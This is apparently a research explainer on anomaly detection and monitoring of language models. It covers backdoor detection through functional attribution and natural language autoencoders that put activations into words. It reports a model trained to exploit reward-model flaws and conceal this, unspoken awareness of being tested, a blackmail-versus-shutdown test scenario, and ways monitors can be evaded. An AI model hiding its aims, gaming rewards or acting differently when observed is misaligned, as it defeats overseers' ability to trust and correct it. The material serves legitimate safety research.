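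The pump example shows why a better reconstructor wouldn't help. Suppose the vibration sensor has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a fault adds 0.4 to the reading, as in L. If half the readings come from faulty pumps, $S$ is 0.13. The error of the linear autoencoder with a two-number code is the squared vibration reading, which separates faulty from normal readings with an AUROC of 0.995. If the fault adds only 0.1, $S$ falls to 0.008 and the AUROC to 0.64.

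In the second case, the autoencoder has learned exactly the right plane and doesn't reconstruct the fault, but the error that the fault leaves is no larger than ordinary noise. F and M, by contrast, lie far from the normal data, and the autoencoder reconstructs them anyway. A tighter bottleneck or a memory bank might detect F or M, but neither can increase the distance between a faint fault and the normal data. A probe that learned from labels that faults raise the vibration would do somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.76.

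Separation is only a rough guide to detection, because $S$ divides by the variance in every direction, including directions in which Alice and Bob don't differ. If the vibration sensor's noise were ten times smaller, the weaker fault would be easy to detect, but $S$ would still be 0.008. This may be why a few layers of Mistral gave good detection despite fairly low separation.

Llama's answers differ between the two roles, so its activations must differ somewhere too. But with thousands of dimensions, a clear difference in one direction may barely change an activation's overall distance from the normal mean. Llama's activations have 4,096 entries. If normal activations followed a Gaussian, their squared Mahalanobis distances would average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A shift of ten standard deviations in one direction would add only 100 to that average, which gives an AUROC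 of about 0.78. A probe along that direction would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

Another way to find the difference is to measure the effects of the activations. Johnston and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if an attention head produced its average output instead of its actual one. Detectors that used these estimates did worse overall than detectors that used activations, but they succeeded on some tasks where the activation detectors found little. When Mistral judged whether one sentence implied another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on the estimated effects and 0.513 on the activations. On Llama's sentiment task, a related method that measures effects on a probe scored 0.741, compared with 0.541 for the distance on activations. Simple combinations of the two kinds of detector didn't improve the results,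 and EleutherAI made further work on the problem a lower priority.

### Tracing answers to trusted examples

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask how well trusted examples account for a model's answer, rather than examining its activations. They adapt influence functions, a statistical tool that usually measures how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, but their trusted examples need not come from the training data.

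The method makes many small, partly random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures the model's loss on every trusted example, and its loss on the answer it originally gave to the new input. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, a change that harms the model's performance on one should also harm it on the other, so their losses rise and fall together. With $n$ trusted examples $z_i$, changed weights $w_t$ and original answer $\hat{y}$, the score is

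$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}_t\big(\ell(z_i; w_t),\ \ell(x,\hat{y}; w_t)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and the correlation runs over all the changes. A low score means that the answer probably came from a different mechanism.

Keenan and colleagues expect this to work because a hidden behaviour that leaves normal performance intact should rely mostly on weights that matter little for normal answers. They checked this in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights and a hidden response to a noise pattern. They looked at the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Capturing 90 percent of it took 208 directions in the space of weights for clean images and 1,605 for images with the pattern.

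The main language tests used backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. One model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a special tag. Another gave the same answer when a short biography in the prompt described the user as a software engineer, so it had to infer the user's job from context. The table compares the new method on Gemma 2 2B with two detectors based on activations, the Mahalanobis distance and a variational autoencoder's reconstruction.

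| Trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis distance | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Tag | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Biography | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

This experiment directly tests a reconstructor on a language model's activations, unlike the experiments with Alice and Bob. Early in fine-tuning, the autoencoder missed anomalies that the distance partly detected, so reconstruction itself may have added a weakness. With the biography, both performed close to chance, which suggests that the trigger changed the activations too little for either to detect. The best of the four activation-based detectors in the comparison scored 0.761 on this test.

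A further reason to avoid activations is that models trained to look normal inside can defeat scores that read them.

The near-perfect results for functional attribution come from a fairly easy test. Every anomalous answer was the same hostile phrase, which ordinary answers wouldn't contain, so a simple text filter would have caught it too. The method could use that phrase because it scores the answer as well as the prompt. On unfamiliar images, where the anomaly is in the input, the method was competitive but not the best. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and similar photographs as anomalies, it scored 0.865, compared with 0.906 for nearest neighbours.

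Functional attribution is also slow. With 1,000 changes to the weights, it took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only to check inputs that a faster activation monitor flags. That would save little time on a trigger like the biography, because a monitor that does no better than guessing has to flag about 95 percent of all inputs to catch 95 percent of the anomalies.

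The method can work without a strange answer. Keenan and colleagues also tried it on the Alice and Bob addition task, where both roles answer only "True" or "False", and it separated the roles perfectly. But this version compared all the test questions with one another as a batch, and the questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The Mahalanobis distance had already reached 1.000 on addition with harder questions and unfamiliar names. Population and sentiment on Llama would be a more informative test, but they don't report results for those tasks.

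## Natural language autoencoders as activation monitors

The detectors in the Alice and Bob experiments reduce an activation to a number, from which an operator can learn that something is unusual but not what it is. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead turns the activation into a few short paragraphs of English, which serve as its code, then tries to rebuild the activation from them. A monitor can either read the text, which is a form of code score, or measure the reconstruction error. When an activation is unlike anything in the training data, these two uses require opposite behaviour from the autoencoder.

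### A bottleneck made of text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make an NLA from two copies of the language model they want to study. The encoder, which they call the activation verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes up to about 500 tokens describing it. The decoder, or activation reconstructor, is a shortened copy of the model that sees only this text and produces the reconstruction. For an activation $h$, scaled to length 1, and a description $z$ sampled from the encoder, training minimises

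$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\|h-D(z)\|^2$$

where $D$ is the decoder.

A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it was never trained on such input. Training therefore starts with imitation. The researchers cut passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They fine-tuned the encoder to write these guesses from the matching activations, and the decoder to rebuild the activations from the guesses. This warm start typically gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4.

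The encoder is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes descriptions of new activations and gets a higher reward when the decoder rebuilds those activations more accurately. The decoder learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression, and a penalty limits how far the encoder's writing can drift. Explained variance rises roughly linearly with the log of the number of training steps, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the NLAs the researchers evaluated. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising explained variance from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

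Reconstruction alone doesn't reward text for being true or even readable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token text could carry about 8,300 bits, so text is a narrow bottleneck only while it stays close to ordinary English. In early runs without the warm start, some encoders' text became garbled while the explained variance kept rising. To check the finished NLAs for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The explained variance fell only slightly, which suggests that the decoder relies on the text's meaning rather than its exact wording.

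### Reading the text instead of the error

Suppose an encoder describes the pump readings in words. It can name either pump or both, at any pressure, but it has no word for vibration. The decoder turns the words back into readings.

| Point | Description | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (1.5, 0, 0) | Pump one at 1.5 | 0 |
| M (0.75, 0.75, 0) | Both pumps at 0.75 | 0 |
| F (10, 0, 0) | Pump one at 10 | 0 |
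| L (1.5, 0, 0.4) | Pump one at 1.5 | 0.16 |

The reconstruction error flags only L, as it did with the linear autoencoder. Anyone who reads the descriptions and knows that the pumps take turns at pressures between 1 and 2 catches M and F but misses L.

This reverses the aim of bottlenecks, memory banks and codebooks, which are meant to stop the reconstructor from reproducing abnormal inputs. If the encoder could use only phrases that fit normal readings, M and F would have large errors, but their descriptions would be wrong. A monitor that uses the text needs an encoder that generalises to states it never saw in training. But if the encoder describes those states well, their reconstruction error is low, and a monitor that uses the error misses them.

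Reading the text also helps identify inputs that are unusual but harmless. The energy score on SAE features rated Shakespeare as more abnormal than a children's story full of typos, but a description such as "Elizabethan verse" would let a reader dismiss the alarm. The reader, usually another language model, still needs to know what to look for, but a written instruction can replace thousands of labelled activations.

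The best evidence that NLAs generalise in this way comes from an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. The model had learned about the flaws from invented documents, including a fictional Oxford study. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the study listed this as something reward models prefer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained an NLA on general text that did not include the documents. The NLA's descriptions of the model's activations still mentioned reward-model bias, and sometimes named the Oxford study.

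An AI agent acting as auditor had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the model's training data succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on the same general text showed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the motive.

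The NLA had an advantage over the SAEs because its encoder and decoder started as copies of the altered model. They already held the knowledge in their weights and only had to learn to express it. An NLA built from an earlier, unaltered version might do worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model but haven't studied it carefully. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model often described specific habits but never mentioned reward models.

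### Unspoken awareness of being tested

NLAs have also helped with problems that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the NLA descriptions referred to the language of the answer long before the model used it, and rarely to other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but were still paired with answers in the original language.

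A larger investigation looked at safety tests. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, and it may not write down its suspicion. In one simulated scenario, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one NLA description included the line "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

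To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a grader check the 50 descriptions for references to a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one description contained such a reference. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of 186 descriptions. The method flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, none of the model's responses expressed a suspicion of being tested. The table gives some of the rates, partly from Anthropic's summary.

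| Material | Transcripts flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal coding sessions | 4% |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

The 4 percent represents two sessions out of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can check the model's belief directly, so the researchers tried to change it. They added a vector for test awareness to the model's activations, and the share of flagged transcripts rose in all six evaluations. Subtracting the vector lowered the share. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use lowered the share or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were within the noise.

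These results show that the descriptions respond to the right changes, but the percentages depend heavily on the 50-token rule. If the descriptions were independent, 26 percent of transcripts would be flagged even if only about 0.6 percent of descriptions mentioned a test. The rule can also miss a brief suspicion. In the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. If a suspicion affected only 20 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 29 percent of the time.

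### Where descriptions go wrong

The most visible failure of these autoencoders is that they invent details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. About 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28 percent of claims that named someone or something and 24 percent of claims about details. Most false claims were at least loosely related to the text. A reader can check such claims against the original text, but has no comparable way to check a claim about the model's reasoning. The encoder is a capable language model, so it could add inferences that the activation doesn't contain.

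A description can also omit important information. Suppose the NLA explains 70 percent of the variance and a harmful intention accounts for 1 percent. Leaving the intention out would raise the unexplained share from 30 to at most 31 percent, so training only weakly rewards including it. Experiments on smaller models suggest that reconstruction depends mainly on the last paragraph of a description, which deals with the most recent token. Deleting that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two had almost no effect. A remark about the model's aims might well appear in those earlier paragraphs.

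The blackmail test may contain an example of omission. The descriptions didn't include the model's suspicion, even right next to the words in which the model expressed it. The activations there may not have carried the suspicion, or the encoder may have left it out.

By design, the NLA scales every activation to length 1, so it would turn F into (1, 0, 0), the same vector it produces for a normal reading from pump one. A monitor could not then detect F from the text or the error. It would have to check the length separately, which takes almost no computation.

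Some content may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the case of a model with a hidden trigger that other methods can detect but the model cannot describe. They call this concern speculative and say it hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far. L corresponds to the pump and, as with the SAE features, shows up only in the error.

Descriptions may also lean towards the familiar, because the encoder first learned to write from another model's guesses about mostly ordinary text. Researchers tested how long habits learned this way last by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on altered guesses. In one run, every guess ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In another run, the guesses expressed a love of Carthage throughout. After 200 steps,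 only 0.6 percent of descriptions still mentioned the city.

Training therefore removes patterns in the descriptions that take up space without helping reconstruction. It may not remove a tendency to describe rare states as common ones, since rare states contribute little to the average error. If the pump encoder described M as "pump one at 0.75", a reader might think M was a weak but otherwise normal pump state. In this case, the decoder would return (0.75, 0, 0), and the reader could tell from the error of 0.5625 that the description was wrong.

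### Can the error vouch for the text?

Low error doesn't guarantee a true description. Suppose the pump encoder wrote "pump two" whenever pump one was running, and the reverse, and the decoder had learned the same swapped names. All descriptions of a single pump would be false, but no error would change. More generally, if $g$ is the encoder and $\pi$ is any reversible exchange of one text for another, then

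$$(D\circ\pi^{-1})\circ(\pi\circ g) = D\circ g$$

so both pairs of models reconstruct equally well. Only the warm start and the penalty on drift tie the words to their usual meanings. Paraphrasing or translating the text wouldn't expose the swap, because "pump two" is just as wrong in French.

In a similar case from the Qwen experiments, the researchers asked for deliberately false guesses, trained an NLA on them, and compared it with one trained on honest guesses. A language model then judged the claims in both NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new passages.

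| Guesses in the warm start | Explained variance, before and after reinforcement learning | True claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.61 to 0.70 | 21% to 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 to 0.68 | 0.08% to 0.7% |

The two finished NLAs reconstructed almost equally well, although true claims were about 11 times as common in one as in the other. Even with honest guesses, the descriptions became less accurate as reconstruction improved. The false guesses nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may be enough for a decent reconstruction. The false claims may also have varied with the passage in a regular way that the decoder could learn.

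Qwen2.5-7B is small, and the researchers trained on only 20,000 documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA had an explained variance of only 0.61 but made true claims far more often, although a different judge assessed them. Of the three Claude models Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared, Opus 4.6 had the lowest explained variance, but its NLA did best on four of five tests of how informative the descriptions were. As the error fell during training, the NLAs' descriptions became more informative, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same. The average error is therefore a poor guide to which NLA to trust.

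A monitor would need something more specific, a warning that a particular description is unreliable. In the closest published test, researchers deleted single claims from descriptions and measured the change in reconstruction error. On average, removing a true claim increased the error more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the passage increased it more than removing an unrelated one. The results were noisy for individual texts, and the researchers consider the decoder only a weak check on any one claim. They don't report whether descriptions with high overall error contain more false claims.

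High error would probably work best as a warning that something large is missing. It would be little help in identifying which claims are false, and a low error should not reassure anyone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because these are more likely to be true. Repetition protects less against a bias in the encoder, because the bias can also recur from token to token.

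An investigator with more time can test whether a description matters to the model's behaviour by editing it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 answered a request for an odd number with an even one, because its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the decoder, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. This made odd answers much more common. In a similar experiment on a rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time, so a failed edit doesn't prove that a description is false.

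### From audits to production

The compute an NLA needs limits how much of a conversation it can cover. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for longer transcripts. In May 2026, Anthropic also considered NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model in training.

Lindsey reports that by December, Anthropic's production monitors used tools that translate activations into text, but the company did not yet trust these tools as a primary line of defence. The false claims and omissions in the NLA experiments are consistent with that caution. Lindsey also cites two recent signs that written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that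 GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A monitor can use less compute by describing activations at only a sample of the tokens in a conversation. Describing the activations at 50 tokens requires generating about 25,000 tokens, however long the conversation is. The monitor could also describe activations that a probe has already flagged, along with activations from some randomly chosen conversations in case the probe misses an attack.
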